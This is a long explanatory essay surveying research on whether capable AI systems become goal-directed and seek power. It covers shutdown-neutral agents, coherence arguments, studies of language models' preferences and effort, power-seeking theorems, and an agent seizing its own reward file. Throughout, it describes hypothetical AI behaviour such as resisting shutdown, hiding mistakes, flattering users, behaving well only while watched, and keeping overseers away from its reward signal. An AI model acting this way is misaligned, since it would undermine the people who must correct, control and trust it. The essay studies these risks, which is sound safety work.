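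All of this depends on the written goal controlling the agent's behaviour. Since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper came out in 2023, developers have made much more use of reinforcement learning on long tasks. This training could give a model aims that aren't written in any file, and a model with such aims might write plans that look harmless. A commenter on the paper's online version also suggested that their agents might be too slow to compete, and pointed out that they hadn't discussed attacks on the underlying model.

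Another critic, Yum, argues that agents that are easier to direct are also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replies that the paper claimed only that such agents reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. This answers the charge that the paper was wrong, but the trade-off remains. An agent that reliably follows a hospital manager's instructions would presumably follow a terrorist's too, unless something else prevented it.

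### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would let an agent keep its ordinary goals but remove its reason to resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the theorem that motivates this proposal. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press to what it expects with it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press. Thornley therefore proposes agents with neither preference, which would prefer one future to another only if both lasted equally long before shutdown.

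In the earlier example, the hospital's agent could either work normally or try to stop the managers from switching it off.

| | Days saved if switched off | Days saved if it keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| It works normally | 20 | 1,020 |
| It tries to stop the managers | 0 | 1,000 |

A maximiser resists because it weights each column by its probability, and resistance gives it a 10% chance of the second column. Thornley's agent compares the rows one column at a time, and it works normally because that is better by 20 days in both columns. It gives no weight to the fact that resistance would make the second column more likely.

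Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between stopping today and running for another year would prefer the extra year as soon as someone added a small benefit to it. Thornley's agent is more like a person who can't say whether they would rather be a musician or a lawyer, and still can't after the lawyer's salary rises by £100. In an early test in small grid worlds, Thornley and colleagues gave simple agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agents learned to vary the length. Thornley also worked on *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests AI agents by inserting shutdown requests into records of their work.

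Thorstad suspects that obedience may not require anything so unusual. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. That preference would explain why the agent obeys a request to stop, but the agent might still prevent people from making one, just as a dog that always drops things on command can learn to eat them out of sight.

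Thorstad mainly objects that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax", meaning that the agent does its job less well. For example, an agent that gives no weight to how long it will run might have little reason to protect itself against a power cut. The hospital's technicians could protect it, but a company that wanted an agent to run unattended for months might choose a less safe one.

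## Will capable AI become goal-directed even if nobody intends it?

Thornley's agents and Scientist AI both depend on people being able to choose what a system pursues, or to build one that pursues nothing. Grace lists three pressures that could undo that choice: the disadvantages of inconsistent preferences, accidents in training, and demand from buyers. If these pressures are strong, keeping capable AI free of goals would take constant effort. They may also favour different kinds of goal-directedness, since a buyer who wants an agent to finish a job isn't asking for a utility maximiser.

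### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It has an apple and $3, and it will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear. The agent accepts each time and ends up with an apple and $2.70. After ten rounds of these trades, it has an apple and no money.

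Philosophers call this a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the same three fruits and points out that the agent is worse off by its own standards if it could have spent the money on more fruit. An agent can also lose money this way without a swindler. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays an extra dollar a week and can't go to the morning classes.

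Coherence arguments generalise from such cases. They rely on theorems such as the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. One is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ to prefer $x$ to $z$. The agent with the fruit breaks this condition. Another is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. The other two concern gambles. Some people use these arguments to predict that AI will be dangerous. They reason that capable systems will stop making avoidable losses and so become utility maximisers, and that utility maximisers will pursue goals in the alarming way Omohundro described.

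### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, attacked the last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let $h$ be a complete history of the world, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every twitch in } h \text{ is the one the robot would in fact make} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

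The robot always gets the maximum score, so it counts as a perfect utility maximiser, yet it doesn't seek power or anything else beyond its next twitch. An observer also can't prove that it is wasting its money. Someone who flies to Paris and back has paid the airline and ended up where they started, but they may have wanted the trip. If consistency is compatible with every possible behaviour, it can't imply that a system will behave as if it had a goal.

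Grace accepts that a consistent system could twitch forever, but thinks it is more useful to ask what consistency makes likely. She also distinguishes how a system looks from what is happening inside it. Two couples might sit in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars are doing the same thing, but only the second couple has a reason to change, and it will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, an observer could explain the gym purchases by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But if it actually values its user's money and weighs it differently in each decision, it has a reason to change how it decides.

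She describes three ways this could happen: a system might correct its own preferences, its makers might correct them, or more consistent systems might outcompete it. She expects the result to resemble the original with less internal conflict. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop an unrelated preference. It will also waste less, so it will push harder towards whatever it already favoured, as a company does when it stops alternating between three chief executives with different plans.

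How much a utility function explains also matters. The twitching robot's function is as long as a full description of its behavior, so it predicts nothing, whereas the three-word goal "win at chess" lets an observer predict moves they have never seen. The forum post *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between consistency and pursuing goals.

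Grace's reply depends on the system having real preferences, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo commented that nobody had explained what these would be in a real machine. She concedes that this is unclear. She is also unsure how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. According to AI Impacts, the pressure could change a system only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to be worth its attention, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

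Even then, an attempt to fix inconsistent preferences can fail. In her later list of counterarguments, Grace describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

### Thornley's objection

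Elliott Thornley, who proposed the agents with no preference about when they stop, thinks coherence arguments fail at an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that the theorems people cite don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that meet the four conditions, but it doesn't show that an agent that breaks one of them will lose anything.

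He focuses on completeness. Recall the person who can't choose between being a musician and being a lawyer, and still can't after the lawyer's salary rises by £100. Suppose they have the lawyer's job at the higher salary. They might swap it for the musician's job, since they don't prefer either, and then swap that for the lawyer's job at the lower salary. Each swap seems acceptable, but together they lower the person's salary by £100.

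Thornley's answer is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. This person has turned down the lawyer's job at the higher salary, so they refuse it at the lower one. They avoid the loss without forming a preference between the two careers.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that all capable agents must become utility maximisers. It also matters for Thornley's own proposal, because an agent that follows the rule has no obvious reason to acquire a preference about how long it runs. But the rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and it doesn't help an agent that keeps paying to swap fruit in a circle. That agent would still do better to change its preferences.

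Pressure toward coherence therefore seems able to make a system's existing goals more consistent, but not to give it its first goals. A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences, so it can't exploit a predictor with no preferences. The predictor's first goals would have to come from something else, and training is the obvious candidate.

### Goals from imitation

Bengio and colleagues suspect that learning to imitate people is one source of implicit agency. Suppose a model's training text includes messages from an employee who is afraid of losing her job. To predict what she writes next, the model has to capture how such people behave, which may include hiding mistakes or making themselves hard to replace. The model can then produce the same behaviour when it generates text.

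A single prediction of the next step a frightened employee would plausibly take achieves nothing by itself. But in a scaffold, a long enough series of these steps could protect the system's position, even though nobody asked for that.

Imitating someone in a new situation also takes much of the reasoning needed to pursue their goals, as with predicting a strong chess player's moves. But a system that gets better at imitating a mediocre chess player will still play at that player's level, rather than winning more games as it would if it got better at pursuing victory. Imitation alone should therefore produce goals of roughly human strength, though thousands of fast copies with a human fear of death would still be worrying.

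Shah regarded imitation as a way to build an agent with no goals of its own. If an assistant helps someone pursue one goal and switches when they switch, the first goal was never its own. This works if the assistant keeps learning from the person it helps. A model whose training ended while its user was pursuing the first goal might keep pursuing it.

### Goals from reward

The second source that Bengio and colleagues identify is training that rewards outputs for their effect on people. Suppose the hospital's managers rate an oracle's answers, giving a frank account of the waiting list six out of ten and a reassuring one eight. Training on these ratings makes the oracle more likely to reassure. If different managers want to hear different things, training also rewards the oracle for telling the managers apart. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter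 users and agree with them, as a current example. Sycophancy can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs.

However, something selected for its effects doesn't necessarily aim at them. Flowers attract bees because colourful ancestors left more seeds, not because flowers plan to attract them. A flattering model might similarly flatter only out of habit. It would fit the definition of a goal-directed system more clearly if it tried something else when flattery failed.

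Long tasks reward exactly that. Suppose a coding task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. An agent that never checks its work succeeds with probability

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$$

If it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it succeeds with probability

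$$0.998^{100} \approx 82\%$$

Training that rewards only finished tasks would reward the careful agent, which repairs its errors, about six times as often as the careless one. At 500 steps, the careful agent still succeeds 37% of the time, while the careless one succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts. To repair errors, an agent has to compare its situation with the result it is supposed to reach, then choose a step that brings it closer to that result. Such training would therefore also reward the pursuit of goals, even if developers thought they were rewarding only good code.

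A machine made of fixed rules could do some of this. For example, it could follow a useful rule like "run the tests after every change" without understanding the goal. But a list of rules covers only the obstacles that came up in training, and when training is varied, a general method for finding ways past obstacles is more useful than a longer list. The resulting network might contain an internal optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues worried about, or a large collection of habits that is hard to distinguish from one.

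This seems the strongest reason to expect goal-directed AI without anyone intending it, at least in the weak sense. It is much weaker evidence about how far the goals extend. An agent trained on tasks that last an afternoon may have no goals beyond that afternoon. Shah later wrote that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning (the kind that trains large neural networks) was more likely to lead to highly capable AI, which made goal-directed systems seem more likely to him, though not certain. Consequence-invariant training would remove the pressure toward goal-directedness, but only by giving up the trial and error that lets agents learn long tasks.

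### What buyers want

Developers could accept that drawback if customers were content with tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that they won't be, for two reasons. Agents act faster and more cheaply because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. A tool that waits for people to make these choices would learn more slowly. Gwern has also pointed out that some work people want to automate requires an agent by definition, such as gathering information, planning how to reach a result and carrying out the plan.

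The cost of waiting for people grows as computing gets cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Suppose the hospital spends $1 on computing for each proposed schedule change and $1 on a manager's time to check it. In three years, the computing would cost less than 2 cents, and the manager's time would make up over 98% of the total. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which raises the pressure to automate those too. They also warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing, which would slow the fall in costs.

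Shah doubted that this economic argument settles the matter. In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (2019), he observed that people want help with their own goals, so the person and machine together need to be goal-directed, but the machine doesn't have to supply the goals. This is persuasive when a hospital manager has an hour to spend with a scheduling tool, but less so when the hospital competes with one that no longer employs a manager for that work.

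Grace has a different reason for expecting buyers to favour systems that pursue a goal fairly well without constantly looking for new ways to advance it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If a strong maximiser with a slightly wrong goal can cause a catastrophe, a weaker one should cause smaller problems first, which customers will notice. For example, a hospital whose agent shortens the queue by exhausting the nurses will look for another agent.

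She imagines an economy full of such systems. One might act like a person trying to make Walmart profitable. It would study competitors and make strategic plans, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because that isn't part of the role. She still expects companies to buy systems with more agency than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

Her argument is plausible for problems that appear quickly and hurt the customer. It is less reassuring about an agent that follows its role only while someone is checking, since customers would have nothing to complain about. It is also about what customers typically want, while the argument from AI Impacts requires only that some systems be strongly goal-directed.

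Estimates of the commercial advantage of agents are scarce. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* is one sentence long and says only that systems that pursue preferences appear likely to be commercially desirable in many cases.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether language models' preferences are consistent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then tested how well a single scale of values could explain each model's choices.

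More capable models fitted such a scale better. One test took three outcomes at random and checked whether a model's preferences among them formed a circle, as with the apple, pear and quince. Random choices would form a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as expected utility requires.

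Mazeika and colleagues also ran two tests that concerned goals more directly. The first used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or bad ending. Larger models tended to value a starting situation according to where it was likely to lead, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. In the second test, models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

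These results fit the coherence argument's prediction that more capable systems will be more consistent. But they don't show that the pressure Grace describes was responsible, since no model was losing money through circular trades and correcting itself. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text explains why larger models come to have similar values. The same text could explain the consistency, if larger models are better at imitating people whose preferences are mostly consistent.

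The questions also forced a choice, so a model with no preference between two outcomes, like Thornley's musician, still had to pick one. And stated preferences may have little influence on behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet they note that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. It isn't clear which answer would guide an agent carrying out a task.

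### Do they try as hard as they can?

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Shah was one of the researchers. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

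where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model should get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full effort, even if the model does the task badly because it isn't very capable.

The tasks involved stacking blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task. They used the results to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 centimetres. If the simulated towers averaged 17 centimetres and the model's real towers averaged 16,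 its score would be $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$.

Other tasks were to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with distracting passages from Wikipedia and actions that went wrong at random. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most fell short of full effort. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

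More capable models didn't reliably put in more effort. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than weaker models when it also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and that order largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This consistency suggests that effort is a fairly stable property of a model.

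The results are mainly evidence about training, and they count against the idea that capability automatically produces determined pursuit of a goal. But they come from models that are well over a year old. Everitt and colleagues couldn't systematically test reasoning models, whose training relies most on rewarding success, because these models often invented the environment's replies. The tests also measured only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. A model that had learned to keep its answers short might have taken few measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the research could even strengthen the market pressure, since a company that wants more determined agents can train them to score well on the measure.

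*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses the problem of telling inability from lack of effort by altering an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required an intermediate goal, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its performance. An agent that such features can distract pursues its goal less consistently than a maximiser would, but it can still do damage.

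### Wrong goals or random mistakes?

If capable systems became steadily more like maximisers, their failures should look increasingly like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and dividing the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

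Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose the hospital's agent has to schedule a scan for a particular day. If it always schedules the scan four days late, its average squared error is 16, all from bias. If it schedules the scan four days early half the time and four days late the other half, the error is still 16, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

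The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, despite similar accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

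Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were less coherent or about the same, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, meaning that as networks grew, their aim improved faster than their reliability in reaching the target.

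Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model won't become an optimiser without considerable effort in training, because almost none of the vast number of ways it could behave amount to optimising one fixed thing. This is a fair challenge to the view that coherence follows automatically from intelligence. But almost no possible network writes grammatical English either, and training finds the ones that do. Rewarding success on long tasks may supply the effort needed to produce an optimiser.

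Their incoherence measure is also easy to misread. It is the share of an agent's squared error that comes from variance, so it can rise even if the agent becomes no more erratic. Suppose an older agent is equally likely to schedule a scan two or six days late. Its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 20%. A newer agent is equally likely to schedule it one day early or three days late. Its squared bias is 1 and its variance is still 4, so its incoherence is 80%. The newer agent's incoherence is higher only because its average error fell from four days to one.

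A consistent error doesn't always reveal a goal either. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may just have learned a false fact. Conversely, an agent pursuing a bad result might try a different route each time, which would look like variance if the researchers scored the route instead of the result.

The findings matter most for training on long tasks, where random errors should accumulate unless something corrects them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't repeat an action such as cancelling a patient's operation and average the results. But it can often check and repair its work, especially in software. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming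 language in under two weeks, which would be hard to explain if errors only accumulated.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, so their models had little opportunity to learn the wrong objective from a badly designed reward. They worry that when the reward is badly designed, greater capability would reduce random errors, and most of the remaining errors would come from the wrong objective.

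## Does having goals lead an AI to seek power?

An agent can pursue the wrong objective without trying to gain power. A scheduling agent that always books scans too late harms patients but leaves the managers in charge. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with almost any goal would find power useful. Researchers have since tried to prove similar claims, but their results support a narrower conclusion than people often draw from them.

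### Four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time.

Suppose the hospital's agent can shut down, which leaves it in the state "off" forever. Or it can continue to a point where it chooses one of three permanent jobs: running the outpatient clinic, the scanners or the operating theatres. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Nobody knows how it values the four end states, so treat each value as an independent random draw between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of the four require the agent to continue, so

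$$P(\text{continuing is best}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

The agent avoids shutdown only because its favourite state is usually somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose an agent can either switch off or continue to a point where it can choose among three jobs. To represent its possible goals, we give "off" and each job a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$. "Off" is a single outcome, so its power is 1/2. The point with three jobs has a power of 3/4, so continuing counts as seeking power under this definition.

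Now suppose the developers have trained the agent to welcome shutdown. The value of "off" is still a random draw between 0 and 1, but the values of the three jobs are draws between 0 and 0.2. Continuing can be best only if "off" also comes out below 0.2, and then only three times in four:

$$P(\text{continuing is best}) = 0.2 \times \frac{3}{4} = 15\%$$

The agent has the same states and choices as before, but it now usually shuts down.

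This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. They take a distribution of values and consider every way of swapping which state gets which values. In this example there are four versions, one for each state that could be the favourite. Continuing is best 15% of the time if the favourite is "off", and 95% of the time if it is any of the jobs, so continuing is usually best in three of the four versions. This count gives all four versions equal weight, even though the developers trained only one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they warn that this may be hard.

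The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare "off" with the point where it chooses a job, and ignore the jobs themselves. If the values of those two states came from the same distribution, it would avoid shutdown only half the time. The theorem about avoiding shutdown assumes an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

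Even a patient agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three end states, and another leads directly to two of those states. The agent has more power at the junction (3/4 compared with 2/3). But the direct route is best two times in three, because it usually leads to the agent's favourite end state, and going through the junction would only take longer.

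### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents rarely find the optimal course of action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument can do without optimality. The argument relies on retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Suppose the four end states have the values 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. Six give the 10 to "off" and 18 give it to a job. Anyone can turn an order that favours "off" into one that favours a job by swapping two values, and there are three ways to do this. If the agent's choice changes with each swap, then

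$$N(\text{continues}) \geq 3\,N(\text{shuts down})$$

where $N$ counts the orders that lead to each choice. The agent doesn't have to choose well. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that reads a number from one to six and picks death only if the number is one. But the argument doesn't apply to a rule that always makes the same choice, whatever its settings. An agent that training had made to shut down on request, whatever its other goals, would be like that.

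They use the video game Montezuma's Revenge to suggest that retargetability increases with ability. The player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword in the rooms beyond. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, whatever reward the researchers offer for each item. A better algorithm would stay for the key if the key was worth more and go for the sword if the sword was. Swapping the two rewards would therefore change where it went. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They think today's agents don't resist shutdown because they can't yet learn such complicated behaviour. (They wrote this in 2022, and the incidents of 2026 bear on it.)

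This is a good reason to think a weak agent's harmlessness is poor evidence that a strong agent with the same goal will be harmless. However, "most reward functions" is still a count of possible functions, and developers don't choose among them at random. The theorem also describes how behaviour depends on the training settings, but doesn't establish what the trained agent is trying to do. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards.

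### Taking control of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an advanced agent that pursues reward. It has to learn from experience what earns reward, and it makes long-term plans in a world it doesn't fully understand.

Suppose the hospital's managers rate such an agent every evening by typing a number from 0 to 10 into a file. The agent might conclude that short queues earn reward. It might also conclude that the number in the file is the reward, however it gets there. While the managers give honest ratings, both explanations predict the same numbers, so Bayes' rule gives

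$$\frac{P(\text{file} \mid \text{ratings})}{P(\text{queues} \mid \text{ratings})} = \frac{P(\text{file})}{P(\text{queues})}$$

Even ten years of ratings would leave the agent exactly as unsure as it was at the start.

The agent could test the file explanation by typing a 10 into the file after a bad day. Suppose it gives that explanation a 10% chance, expects honest ratings to average 7, and plans for another 1,000 days. If the explanation is right, controlling the file would add three points a day, or about 3,000 in total. The test is worth about 300 points on average and risks at most one day's rating. The agent would find that the file explanation is right, because that is how the managers built the system. It would then have a reason to keep them away from the file permanently. Even with a perfect rating every day, it could use more resources to make an interruption slightly less likely.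 In an article on the news site The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

The argument requires several assumptions. The agent has to come up with explanations at least as well as a person would, and judge sensibly which ones are worth testing. It can't begin with a strong bias against the explanation that the signal itself is the reward. The agent must lose little by running the test, and it must have some way to control the signal. It must also be able to beat the people who try to stop it.

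Cohen and colleagues discuss some ways to avoid the problem and their main concerns about each. Developers could limit how far ahead the agent plans, train it to imitate people, or use quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best.

The argument seems strong for the agent it describes, but today's agents may be different. Training may have given the hospital's agent habits that shorten queues, or a desire for short queues for their own sake. In either case, it would gain nothing by typing its own ratings. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so it may receive no reward after training. An agent that had nevertheless learned to care about its ratings would be more worrying.

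### Useful for most goals, or likely to be pursued?

Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue whatever would help achieve a wide range of goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (*Instrumental Divergence*) and Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) think this claim needs its own argument.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, few will rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Most people wouldn't find ruling the world appealing even if they expected to succeed.

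Gallow tests whether the usefulness of power makes an AI likely to seek it by imagining a perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires are random. He finds that she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose she can choose either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and each outcome's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best only about 29% of the time, rather than a third of the time, because the average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value is.

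Sia also leans toward keeping her current desires, as Bostrom predicted. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, because once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate. That seems right about the agent after the change, but Omohundro's chess robot would judge the change beforehand, while it still wanted to play chess.

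Finally, Sia has some tendency to keep her options open, which is closest to what Turner and colleagues found. Gallow explains that an early choice that leads to more options is part of more possible plans, which counts in its favour, but it also makes her future less predictable, which conflicts with her preference for certainty. He says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep options open, since it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

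Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent would have to avoid shutdown to disempower humanity, but it may avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. The hospital's agent, for example, could try to stay in operation by being too useful to replace. Turner and colleagues do suggest that optimal agents will gather resources at other agents' expense, but they call this a conjecture.

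He also thinks designers could exploit the counting argument. Suppose they replaced "off" with Dreamland, a group of nine harmless states that the agent could move between but never leave. If the agent's values were random, its favourite of the 12 end states would be one of the three jobs only a quarter of the time, so it would usually choose Dreamland. If the counting argument works, this is an easy solution to the problem. Someone might object that a clever agent would treat all nine states as much the same, but then counting states is no longer a reliable guide to what the agent will choose. The same doubt applies to the three jobs. In the original setup with "off", an agent that valued the jobs equally would continue only half the time instead of three-quarters.

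The third and most serious objection is that an agent pursues the values it has, so swapped versions of those values matter only if its training could easily have produced them. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the possible orders would favour some crime. This doesn't make Thorstad any likelier to commit one, because he didn't get his values by drawing them from the list.

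This means that "three times in four" can't be read as a forecast. But it doesn't show that training will produce good values, and Thorstad is more optimistic about that than his evidence justifies. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That shows it could recognise the moral objection in a conversation, but an agent partway through a long task might recognise the same objection and act despite it.

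### When an agent's options can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes these criticisms seriously and tries to work out what is left of the argument that goals lead an AI to seek power. In his model, an agent faces a tree of decisions and chance events. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every possible final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

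Suppose one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another branch offers, and more. A maximiser can do at least as well on the larger branch, whatever its goals, since it can ignore the extra options. Now suppose the larger branch extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as having more money might. Then any maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will do strictly better there, because it can improve on the smaller branch's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This argument doesn't involve swapping values, so Thorstad's third objection doesn't apply.

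Survival roughly fits the pattern. An agent that stays on can usually choose to do nothing, which has about the same result as being off. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation, and it could easily be wrong in the hospital example. If the managers planned to replace the agent with a better scheduler, an agent that stayed on and did nothing would still block the replacement.

Most real choices open some options and close others, so it may be impossible to say which alternative gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the agent can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected value the agent can get from each alternative.

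| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the others 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

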